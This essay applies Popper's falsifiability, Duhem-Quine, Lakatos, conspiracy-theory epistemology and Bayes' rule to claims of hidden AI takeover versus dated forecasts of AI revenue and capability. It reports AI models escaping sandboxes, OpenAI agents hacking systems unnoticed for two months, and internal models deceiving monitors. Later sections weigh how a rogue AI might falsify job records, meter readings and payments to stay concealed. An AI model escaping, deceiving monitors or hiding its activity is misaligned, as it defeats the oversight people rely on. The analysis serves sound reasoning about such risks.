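# Telling unfalsifiable claims of hidden AI takeover from testable predictions about AI progress

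## Claims of hidden takeover and forecasts of AI progress

Claims about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how easily they can be checked. Some name a quantity and a date, so anyone can check on that date whether they came true. Others describe events that would leave nothing to check, such as an AI system seizing power and hiding what it has done. Philosophers of science have discussed this difference for about a century, mostly as falsifiability. It now matters in practice because AI developers have begun to discover, weeks afterward, what their own systems were doing.

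### Three statements

In March 2025, a writer using the pseudonym A. Nobody posted an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the Effective Altruism Forum. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A. Nobody argues that one AGI would destroy its rivals in a single sudden strike. Researchers would see only that an advanced system had stopped working and would blame a technical fault. The winner would then "hide all evidence that a war even took place".

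On 3 August 2026, a columnist for the South African news site Daily Maverick wrote that it was "entirely possible that, right now, some model has broken out somewhere" without anyone knowing. Reuters had just reported that AI models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test them. Nobody noticed the escapes until later reviews.

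Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a list of forecasts in January 2026. One was for the combined revenue of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, multiplied by twelve to give a yearly rate. The December 2025 figure was $30.5 billion. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, meaning she thought the result was equally likely to be higher or lower. She put a 20% chance on a figure below $60 billion and a 20% chance on one above $300 billion.

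A. Nobody's essay is openly speculative and describes a war that might come. In it, the winner disguises the failures of AI projects as ordinary ones, and a long quiet with "nothing to report" means that it has already won. If someone claims that this war has already happened, neither a run of unexplained failures nor the absence of one can count against the claim. The essay also lists signs worth looking for, including unexplained spikes in electricity use and damage to a model's files that looks deliberate. Only the idea of perfect concealment, when applied to the present, cannot be tested by any observation.

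If the escape the columnist describes has happened, we would expect to see nothing unusual today, because the columnist supposes that nobody has noticed it. A later review could still expose it, as reviews exposed the earlier escapes. But a review that found nothing would do little to refute the columnist, who named no company, model or period and claimed only that an escape was possible.

In January 2027, companies will be able to calculate the revenue figure that Cotra forecast, and recent numbers for most of it are already available. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic reported about $81 billion as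 of 31 October. The two companies total about $131 billion before counting xAI, which is somewhat above Cotra's median and well inside her range. Growth was fast for most of the year, and You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the same two companies at a combined $105 billion by late August.

Cotra specified December's revenue times twelve, whereas Anthropic's figure annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. Its recorded revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Growth during the autumn presumably explains part of the gap, but the choice of measure can clearly change the total by billions of dollars. In this case, it is unlikely to push the total out of her range.

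### Terms

An *AI takeover* is an event in which AI systems gain control over decisions or resources and people cannot take that control back. Cotra's list includes a stricter version, "unrecoverable loss of control", in which a population of AI systems operates free of any human or organization, and even a highly coordinated effort by the US military could not destroy it or regain control of it. Neither definition requires anyone to notice the loss of control.

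A *hidden-takeover claim* is any claim that a takeover, or the start of one, has already happened unnoticed. The columnist's remark comes close to being one, if a model loose on the internet counts as a start. A *full-concealment claim* is a hidden-takeover claim in which the AI also removes every trace, so that nothing observable would differ.

A *forecast* is a statement, made in advance, that an event will happen or a quantity will reach some value by a given date, preferably with a probability attached. An observation is *evidence* for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. A power surge at a data centre is evidence of hidden AI activity only if such activity makes surges more common. If a takeover were fully concealed, every observation would be as probable as it would be without one, so no observation could be evidence for or against it.

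### Popper's criterion

The best-known account of how unfalsifiable claims differ from testable ones comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, the text of a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1953. He traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, where many of his friends admired Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology" because these theories seemed able to explain everything. Popper once described to Adler a child's case that did not seem to him to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings well. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper's worry was that Adler had interpreted each earlier case using the theory and then counted it as support.

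Popper illustrated the point with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the first act as repression and the second as sublimation, the redirection of an impulse into something worthy. An Adlerian can explain both by feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory could not explain. He came to see this as the theories' weakness, though admirers considered it their great strength.

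Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so that stars near the edge of the sun should appear slightly displaced away from it. The sun's glare usually hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse, photograph them again at night, and compare the distances on the two plates. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the displacement. Popper was struck by the risk Einstein had taken, because a clear absence of the effect would have refuted the theory. Popper adds in a footnote that classical physics can also yield about half of the displacement if one treats light as a stream of projectiles. The test therefore depended on the size of the shift as well as its existence, which is one reason that predicting a number makes for a better test than predicting only a direction.

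Popper concluded from this contrast that a scientific theory must be *falsifiable*, meaning that it must rule out at least one possible observation. He added that falsifiability comes in degrees, and that a theory that rules out more runs a greater risk of being refuted. The same is true of forecasts. Cotra's middle range, from $60 billion to $300 billion, spans a factor of five, and someone who had given $100 billion to $120 billion with the same confidence would have run a much greater risk of being wrong. No single result could refute her forecast outright, as one could have refuted Einstein's prediction, because she gave a 40% chance that the figure would fall outside her range. A bad miss would still count against her, and a series of misses would count heavily.

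Popper described two ways in which people protect their claims from refutation. Astrologers make predictions so vague that hardly anything could contradict them. Marx's followers, he argued, started with testable predictions, but when these failed, they reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. His remedy was to decide in advance which observations would refute a theory. It is hard to see what observation a believer in a fully hidden AI takeover could name, since they can treat reports of misbehaving AI as confirmation and a lack of reports as evidence that the AI is good at hiding.

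### Untestable in principle, untestable for now, and untested

"You can't test that" may describe any of three situations, and people who argue about AI often run them together.

A claim is untestable in principle when no possible observation would count against it. The full-concealment claim is untestable in this sense, and better instruments would not help, because the claim includes the failure of every instrument. This does not make the claim false. No observation could support the denial, that no perfectly concealed AI is running the world, so if untestable claims were false, the claim and its denial would both be false, which is impossible. There may be good reasons to think the claim very improbable, but they have to be separate from its untestability.

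Other claims are untestable only for now, because they rule something out but nobody can yet make the observation that would test them. In July 2025 the podcast host Joe Rogan asked Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, whether an AI might already be hiding its abilities. Yampolskiy answered, "We would not know. And some people think it's already happening", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*. A complete understanding of a model's internal computations would reveal a hidden ability or show that there was none. Researchers do not have that understanding today, but they may get it, and the claim would then be testable.

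Whether a claim can be tested also depends on who has access to the evidence. In August 2026 another podcast host, Dwarkesh Patel, wrote that it was "totally consistent with public evidence" that rogue agents had established themselves inside OpenAI's systems after 12 July and could keep running there; The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the passage. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.) The public has no way to check this, though OpenAI staff with the right logs might. A specific claim about a company's computers can therefore be as hard for outsiders to test as a claim about the distant future. Patel's wording also commits him to little, because the public evidence may be equally consistent with there having been no such agents, in which case it supports neither view.

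The last and simplest case is a testable claim that has not been tested yet. Einstein's prediction was one before the eclipse, and Cotra's revenue forecast will be one until the December figures are in. There is no reason yet to credit or fault an untested forecast, however sensible or silly it sounds.

Popper insisted that his criterion did not measure truth or importance. He thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly and that parts of their work might one day enter a testable psychology. He also believed that nearly all scientific theories began as myths, and gave Empedocles' ancient theory of evolution by trial and error as an example. In his view, though, nobody can properly say that observation supports an untestable claim.

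### AI at the end of 2026

Public AI models now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more, and the leading companies hold stronger models that they have not released. With the help of one such model, an unreleased Claude, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios, adds that the most advanced internal systems reportedly give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence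 METR considered most useful from the published version, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. At OpenAI, agents hacked through one system after another for two months without anyone realizing, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* recounts. We therefore cannot dismiss the Daily Maverick columnist's remark as science fiction, because something rather like it had been true a few weeks before the column was written.

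### Why the sorting matters

The same person, even a careful one, often makes both forecasts and claims that nobody can check, and Cotra is an example. She was one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing afterwards that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she marked her opinions on the incident as personal.

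The remark gives a percentage, as a forecast might, but no date and no scale for measuring how far the world has moved towards takeover. Even if no takeover occurs for twenty years, the incident might still have been halfway to one, and no later event could show that the right figure was 20%. The remark may be worth something, since Cotra had access to material that few outsiders have seen, but its worth depends entirely on how much one trusts her judgement.

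Her dated forecasts, by contrast, can be checked against results, so anyone can see how far off she was and in which direction. For 2025 she predicted AI revenue of about $17 billion, and the published result was $30.5 billion. In the same survey, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark (a standard test of AI ability). In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best model would have a *time horizon* of 24 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert that long. The best measured figure then was just under five hours. By February a new model had reached roughly twelve hours, with an error range from about 5 to 66, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

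Several organizations now collect such forecasts from many people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks back at a survey whose questions ranged from benchmark scores and revenue to humans losing control of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is part of a monthly series intended to provide precise predictions "rather than overconfident proclamations". With results from enough questions, readers can judge whose probabilities deserve attention.

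They show much less about takeover, even when a forecaster gives a probability and a date. Cotra gave unrecoverable loss of control a 0.5% chance of happening by the end of 2026. If it doesn't happen, she will have been right to expect that, but so will everyone who considers the idea absurd. This forecast can therefore hardly distinguish her from other forecasters, whereas her revenue forecast can. A reader who trusts her remark about being halfway to takeover because her revenue forecast turned out well needs a separate argument that being right about revenue makes her more reliable about takeover.

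## How to find out what a claim rules out

It helps to know which observations would count against a claim before judging whether it is likely. Anyone can work this out on paper in four steps.

1. Write the claim down as a single sentence that its author would accept.
2. List the observations that would count against it.
3. Next to each observation, note who could make it and by when.
4. List the *auxiliary assumptions*, meaning whatever else has to be true before the claim leads to a prediction at all.

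Dwarkesh Patel's remark about rogue agents at OpenAI might be restated as a plain assertion: "Since 12 July, AI agents that nobody directs have been running on OpenAI's computers." A complete list of the programs on those computers, with an approved purpose for each, would count against it. Only OpenAI's staff could draw up such a list today. The auxiliary assumptions are that the list is complete and that no agent has disguised itself as an approved program.

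Patel's own wording was more cautious than that sentence. Deciding which wording of a claim to examine is often the hardest step, because readers tend to remember the alarming version, while the author can point to the cautious one when challenged.

### Claims that something exists

"There is a hidden AI somewhere" is an *existential statement*, because it asserts only that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. Finding one hidden AI would prove it, but no search could refute it, because the AI might be wherever nobody has looked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. The denial, "There is no hidden AI anywhere", is a *universal statement*, like "All swans are white". Finding one hidden AI would refute it, but no number of unsuccessful searches could prove it.

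Popper made the point with a deliberately silly example in *Conjectures and Refutations*. Suppose someone claims that there is a series of Latin couplets which, spoken in the right manner at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear, with two small horns and a cloven hoof. If a recital fails, the speaker may have chosen the wrong couplets or the wrong time. Because a single success would verify the claim, some of Popper's philosopher friends considered it an empirical statement that happened to be false. Popper asked how they could know it was false, since no observation could refute it. He thought it was false too, but he wanted to be free to reject it on grounds other than observation.

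People who suspect that a hidden rogue AI exists never have to concede after a failed search, but people who deny it can never finish proving their case, and a single discovery could refute them. Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026) recounts how anyone who still believed in July 2026 that AI models stay inside their test environments had to give up that belief when OpenAI reported that its escaped models had attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code.

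An existential statement can become testable when it is part of a larger theory. Popper's example was element 72, hafnium. Chemists searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of its properties. Bohr expected it to resemble zirconium, and two of his colleagues in Copenhagen, Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy, found it in zirconium ore. Because the theory implied where to look and what they should see there, their search could have contradicted its predictions.

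Details make a claim about hidden AI easier to test. If the claim names a place and a period, the search is limited enough for somebody to complete. If it describes a mechanism, such as how the AI obtains or pays for computing power, the searcher knows what to look for.

### One claim in four wordings

The worry that an AI is at large can take at least four forms, which differ enormously in what they rule out.

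The full-concealment claim is that an AI rules the world and hides every sign of it. This claim is far stronger than the other wordings, yet it gives nobody anything to look for. Strictly speaking, a genuine sign of the ruling AI would refute it, because the AI would have failed to hide that sign. But the sign would also show that an AI rules the world, and no such sign would appear if people were still in charge.

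*Some AI somewhere runs outside its developer's control.* This is literally true but not very interesting, because several companies publish models for anyone to download and cannot control what a copy does on someone else's computer. Whoever makes the claim presumably means an AI that no person or organization directs. That version resembles Popper's spell, since finding one such AI would prove it but no search could refute it.

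*A copy of a frontier model has run on rented computers since August 2026, with nobody directing it.* (A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.) The claim now includes a period, a kind of place and a mechanism. A large model needs many expensive chips, and the owners of rented computers keep accounts and send bills. If every rental company in the world accounted for all its suitable machines since August and found no such copy, the claim would be false. Nobody can do this check today, because the companies operate in many countries and a bill shows how much computing a customer bought, not what the customer did with it. The claim is untestable for now, although each company that checks and finds no copy leaves fewer places where one could be.

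*That copy has run on cluster C at company D since August 2026, in unauthorized jobs that appear in the cluster's records.* A cluster is a group of linked computers, and the software that assigns its work normally records each job. Company D's engineers could compare these records with the jobs that staff and customers requested. If every record matched a request, the claim would be false. An unmatched record would not prove the claim, since an employee secretly mining cryptocurrency would leave one too. The engineers would still have to show that the job ran the model and that no person was responsible for it.

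| Wording | What it rules out | Who could observe that | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI rules and hides everything | Nothing that would suggest people are still in charge | Nobody | Nothing |
| Some AI somewhere runs with nobody directing it | Nothing | Nobody | One such AI |
| A copy of a frontier model has run on rented computers since August 2026, undirected | A full account of all suitable rented machines since August, with no such copy | All the rental companies together | One such copy, running since August |
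| The copy has run on cluster C since August, and the records show its jobs | Records for cluster C in which every job has an approved purpose | Company D, probably within days | Unmatched entries that engineers trace to the undirected copy |

If the cluster claim is true, then so are the claim about rented computers and the claim that some AI somewhere runs undirected. Each added detail makes the claim easier to refute but less likely to be true. Refuting a detailed version does not refute the vaguer ones. Clean records at company D would refute the cluster claim but barely count against the "somewhere" claim. A person who began with the cluster claim can therefore always fall back on "somewhere" without contradicting themselves, but they give up the part that was worth checking.

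### When a prediction fails

Because the cluster claim ends with "that appear in the cluster's records", clean records would refute it. Without those words, the claim would predict what the records show only if we also assumed that they were intact. A believer could then respond to clean records by rejecting that assumption and saying that the AI had deleted its entries.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty early in the twentieth century. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes him as saying that a physicist can test only "a whole group of hypotheses", never one in isolation. Let H be the cluster claim without its last words, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the auxiliary assumptions: that the records are intact, that the list of approved jobs is correct, that the copy is not hiding inside an approved job, and so on. Together they imply O, an unmatched entry in the records. If O does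 not occur, this shows only that at least one of H and A₁ to Aₙ is false. Anyone determined to keep H can reject one of the assumptions instead.

Popper allowed for this in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his main work on scientific method, where he wrote that predictions follow from a theory with the help of "other statements, previously accepted". The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further than Duhem. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he attacked the idea that each meaningful statement can be translated into statements about immediate experience. He concluded that we test our beliefs against experience as a body, and that a person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the rest. On this view, someone could keep believing in the rogue copy on cluster C whatever company D's engineers found.

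Another American philosopher, Larry Laudan, thought people made too much of this. The introduction to a reprint of Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* summarizes his view that the thesis is either true and innocuous or dramatic and false. Logic alone never forces anyone to abandon H, but it doesn't follow that every choice of what to blame is equally reasonable. Company D could run a harmless job without approval and see whether an entry appears. If it does, a believer who blames the record-keeping must explain why it worked for the test job and failed for the AI.

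The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging changes made to rescue a theory by whether they predict anything new. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if its changes predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true, and *degenerating* if its changes only explained failures after they happened.

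Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for Mercury, whose orbit also departed slightly from the theory, and proposed a planet called Vulcan close to the sun. Astronomers searched for Vulcan and never found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. The proposal was wrong but still respectable, because it gave astronomers something to look for.

Suppose company D's job records are clean. One believer replies that the AI deleted its entries but cannot reach the electricity meter, so the meter will show more power than the recorded jobs needed. Another replies that the AI has altered everything that might have exposed it. Only the first reply adds a prediction that could turn out to be false. It therefore satisfies Popper's rule, which was to accept a new assumption only if it leaves the claim more exposed to refutation than before. But if the meter reading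 is normal, and the believer then makes new predictions about network traffic and later about payments, none of which is confirmed, the series of revisions is degenerating by Lakatos's standard even though each step obeyed Popper's rule.

### When someone may be hiding the evidence

Boudry and Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, distinguish two things that can protect a belief from criticism. An *immunizing strategy* is an argument that someone brings in from outside to defend the belief, while an *epistemic defence mechanism* is a feature of the belief itself that has the same effect. A believer who answers a clean audit by accusing the auditors of taking money from AI companies is using an immunizing strategy. The full-concealment claim has a defence mechanism, because concealment is part of the claim.

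People sometimes switch between a strong and a weak version of a theory. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this to a medieval castle with a stone tower, the motte, and open land around it, the bailey. People want the land but can't easily defend it, so they withdraw to the tower when attacked. Here the bailey would be "An AI is already running the company", and the motte would be "nobody can rule out that a model has escaped". Writing the claim down makes the switch easier to spot.

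Conspiracy theories have a particularly strong defence against contrary evidence. *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) lists the usual replies: someone planted the evidence, someone bribed the witness, or the investigators were in on the plot. It adds that these are more than lame excuses, since they follow from the logic of a conspiracy theory. Real conspirators might well do all of these things.

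For this reason, the philosopher Brian Keeley thought that unfalsifiability was the wrong complaint. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) points out that scientists can usually assume that nature isn't trying to hide. Investigators of the Watergate and Iran-Contra affairs faced people who were hiding what they had done, and insisting strictly on falsifiability might have made the investigators give up too early. The same holds for AI. Agents at OpenAI went unnoticed for two months, so the first clean log isn't necessarily a reason to drop a suspicion about cluster C.

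Keeley's own complaint is about what happens next, and his example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. In one popular theory, agents of the federal firearms bureau knew of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so believers had to add the FBI to the cover-up. Journalists didn't report it either, so believers had to add some of them too. With each addition, believers distrust another institution whose job is to find things out, and they eventually undermine the grounds for believing anything. Keeley thinks each addition should make the theory less believable.

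A hidden-AI theory can grow in the same way, from the job records to the electricity meter and then to the outside auditors. But Keeley's argument only partly applies here, because it relies partly on human weakness. Among so many officials, somebody would feel guilty or talk to a lover. An AI that falsifies a meter reading doesn't need the electricity company's staff to keep a secret, and copies of one model may have no reason to inform on each other. As the theory grows, though, the AI must have tampered with more separate systems without making a mistake, including some that aren't on any network, such as printed bills. That still makes the theory less believable, though probably less quickly than adding human conspirators would.

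In the most extreme version of the claim, the AI controls every source of information. Reports of what AI systems can do, and of incidents like the one at OpenAI, reach the public through the same sources as the reassuring reports. If the AI could have forged the reassuring reports, it could also have forged the alarming ones, so the believer can no longer rely on them as a reason to suspect it.

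Conspiracy theories also draw on what Keeley calls *errant data*, facts that the accepted account fails to explain or that seem to contradict it. In the Oklahoma case, one such fact was that the bomber drove away in a car without licence plates. A large computer cluster will produce plenty of errant data in an ordinary month, such as crashed jobs and gaps in the logs. Keeley argues that even the best theory shouldn't fit all the data, because some of the data are wrong. An unexplained log entry is a good reason to investigate, but collecting a hundred of them doesn't show that they have a common cause.

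### Ranking claims by what they rule out

In a 1983 essay, Laudan objected to attempts to separate science from everything else. He argued that the sciences are too varied for any one set of conditions to pick them out, and he wanted to drop words such as "pseudo-science". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* calls the essay a "death certificate" for the problem of separating them, but adds that philosophers have since returned to the problem. One of them, Massimo Pigliucci, argues against Laudan's verdict that the question is uninteresting and intractable.

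In *McLean v. Arkansas* (1982), Judge William Overton ruled that creation science was not science, partly because nobody could test or falsify it. *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006) records Laudan's reply that creation science is testable and falsifiable. He thought its claims about the age of the Earth, for instance, had been tested and had failed, so calling them untestable was too lenient. Dismissing the cluster claim about AI as "unfalsifiable" would be a similar mistake, because it would give company D an excuse not to look at its records.

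Boudry, writing without Braeckman, thinks Laudan treated two separate problems as one. The first, which Boudry calls territorial, is where science ends and neighbouring fields such as philosophy begin. A rough answer to it is good enough. The second, the normative problem, is how to tell sound inquiry from counterfeit inquiry. It has practical consequences, and Boudry thinks philosophers can make progress on it without a neat definition.

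Ranking claims about AI by how falsifiable they are is often enough, without dividing them into falsifiable and unfalsifiable. Popper suggested that one claim is more falsifiable than another if every observation that would refute the second would also refute the first, and at least one further observation would refute only the first. By this rule, the cluster claim ranks above the claim about rented computers. A worldwide check that found no undirected copy would refute both, while clean records at company D would refute only the cluster claim. Both rank above the claim that an undirected AI exists somewhere, which no observation would refute.

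The rule can't rank many pairs of claims. A claim about cluster C can be false while a similar claim about another company's cluster is true, and vice versa, so neither is more falsifiable in Popper's sense. The rule is even less useful for comparing a claim about a cluster with a revenue forecast. But people most often need to compare versions of the same claim, especially those before and after a revision, and the rule usually gives a clear answer in those cases.

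### The charge that AI warnings are a hoax

The four steps apply equally to the claims of people who reject warnings about AI. On 14 September 2026, US president Donald Trump wrote that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had called for more government oversight. Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026) reports that on the same day he called Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and told him that AI "will not be taking over the rest of the world".

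The prediction that AI will not take over is separate from the charge that warnings of a takeover are a hoax. A single takeover would refute the prediction, but it has no end date, so nobody will ever be able to declare it correct. The hoax charge means that the people giving the warnings know the warnings are false. They could instead be sincere and mistaken, in which case there would be no takeover and no hoax.

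Evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them would count against the charge that the warnings are a hoax. Private messages would be the best source, but few outsiders can read them. Some evidence is public. Financial Express reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It also reports that thousands of people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had signed a letter in July urging the government to get involved in regulating AI. If the warnings are a hoax, either these people are all taking part in it or their employers have fooled them about their own work.

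Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He offered this as grounds for suspicion, but people who expect to lose money by giving a warning are more likely to be sincere than people who expect to profit from it. This isn't decisive, since established companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Trump also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. This claim is harder to test because he did not say who had conspired or what they had done. Anews reports that China's minister of state security had just warned that AI endangered his country's security, while The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* mentions that Beijing had recently dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings. Trump's charge is compatible with either attitude.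 He also likened the warnings to the Russia investigation and both of his impeachments. Keeley lists linking seemingly unrelated events as a mark of unwarranted conspiracy theories, but he concedes that Watergate had every mark on his list, so Trump's comparison doesn't show that he is wrong.

Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories at Southern Methodist University in Texas, discusses these remarks in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026). He objects that Trump, without offering evidence of a plot, treated the debate as a hidden effort to help a foreign adversary. Dow is just as critical of some opponents of AI. He finds it reasonable to suspect that AI companies withhold information, but thinks it goes much further to believe that they are deliberately destroying jobs to make people depend on a universal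 basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

Dow accepts that conspiracies occur and that organizations coordinate in secret and conceal damaging information. He sees a problem when someone will consider no explanation except a secret plot and treats contrary evidence as further proof of it. Popper also accepted that conspiracies happen, but he thought they seldom succeed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*. However, failed plots are easier to discover, so the known cases may make conspiracies look less successful than they are.

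Some philosophers would remove the stigma from the term "conspiracy theory". Dentith's *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* defines it as a theory about two or more people working together in secret towards some end. By that definition, the official account of the Oklahoma City bombing is a conspiracy theory, and the courts convicted the conspirators. Calling a claim a conspiracy theory is therefore no reason to believe or reject it. An investigator can do little with "AI companies are hiding the truth", but can check "company D withheld its August incident report from the regulator" by finding out whether the regulator received the report.

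Warnings about AI need the same treatment. Critics call the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, unfalsifiable, and milder warnings can be hard to refute too. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that he worried a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" in six to twelve months, according to ABC News. This includes a date, but a normally working internet in September 2027 would not refute him, because he wrote only about what a swarm could do. A testable version could be that by then a swarm will be able to seize most of the machines in a closed test network of a stated size, with stated defences. If the best available agents tried and failed, that would count against the prediction.

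## How to weigh a claim that fits every observation

No observation can test the full-concealment claim, but anyone who hears it still has to decide how seriously to take it. Probability theory helps because it determines how much any observation should change their confidence in it.

### Bayes' rule

The rule for changing one's confidence goes back to Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose essay on the subject appeared after his death. It is simplest in terms of *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

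odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The *prior* is the probability a person gives the claim before considering the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality figures as an example. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen one died were about 1 to 114. Suppose we learn that the person was 75 or older. Of the people who died, 57% were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives about 1 to 11, or a probability of roughly 8%.

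The same steps work for claims about AI, but the numbers are usually guesses. Suppose someone gives a prior of 1% to the claim that a rogue agent is running in a particular data centre. Suppose also that the chance of an unexplained power surge in any month is 30% if the agent is there and 10% if it isn't. A surge then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of the claim from 1% to about 2.9%. A month without a surge has a ratio of 70 to 90, or about 0.78, and lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.8%. These figures are illustrative, as are all later probabilities of hidden AI activity.

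### A likelihood ratio of 1

If an AI takeover were perfectly concealed, every observation would be as probable as it would be if people were still in charge. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, so no observation changes the odds between the two claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible observation is more probable under one than the other. By that standard, the claim of a perfectly concealed takeover and the claim that people are in charge have the same empirical content.

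The probability of such a claim therefore depends entirely on the prior, and evidence can't reduce disagreements about it. If two people give a testable claim probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, and then see evidence that is a thousand times more probable if the claim is false, their probabilities fall to about 0.01% and 0.0001%. They still differ by a factor of about a hundred, but both now think the claim is almost certainly false. If the claim were instead that a perfectly concealed AI exists, no observation would move them from 10% and 0.1%.

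A prior need not be arbitrary, though. The encyclopedia's article suggests judging it by considerations such as how simple the hypothesis is, whether someone made it up to fit the facts, and whether it has a believable mechanism. The article adds that people often can't give a single figure and should give a range instead. For the full-concealment claim, the range will be wide, but one feature of the claim limits its upper end.

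### What concealment costs

The full-concealment claim is really two claims joined by "and": an AI has taken over, and it has hidden every trace. The probability of both is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

P(takeover and perfect concealment) = P(takeover) × P(perfect concealment, given takeover)

If someone gives a takeover a 1% probability and thinks one takeover in a hundred would be perfectly concealed, their probability for a perfectly concealed takeover is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. No search can disprove this claim, but its prior is lower because it requires perfect concealment as well as a takeover.

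The second factor is itself a product. To leave no trace, the AI must falsify the job records, the electricity readings, the payments, and whatever else people might check. We can't multiply the chances of success as if they were independent, because an AI that can falsify job records is probably also better than most at falsifying meter readings. Suppose it has a 50% chance of falsifying the records, a 70% chance of falsifying the meter readings if it has managed the records, and an 80% chance of falsifying the payments if it has managed both. The chance that it falsifies all three is then 28%.

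An AI that has secretly taken over also has to stay hidden. If it has a 99.9% chance of leaving no lasting trace on any given day, and each day is independent of the others, it has about a 69% chance of leaving none for a year. With a 99% chance per day, it has less than a 3% chance of lasting the year. A claim that the takeover happened in 2023 is therefore less plausible than a claim that it happened last week.

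A believer may reply that we should expect an AI capable of seizing power to hide that it had done so, and may put the second factor at 90%. A. Nobody's essay about warring AGIs takes roughly this view. The claim of a hidden takeover is then nine-tenths as probable as takeover itself. But it can never be more probable than takeover, so the believer still needs a reason to think that one has happened. The known incidents give little support to the 90% either, since investigators eventually discovered them. They are weaker evidence against it than they seem, though, because a perfectly hidden escape would not be among them.

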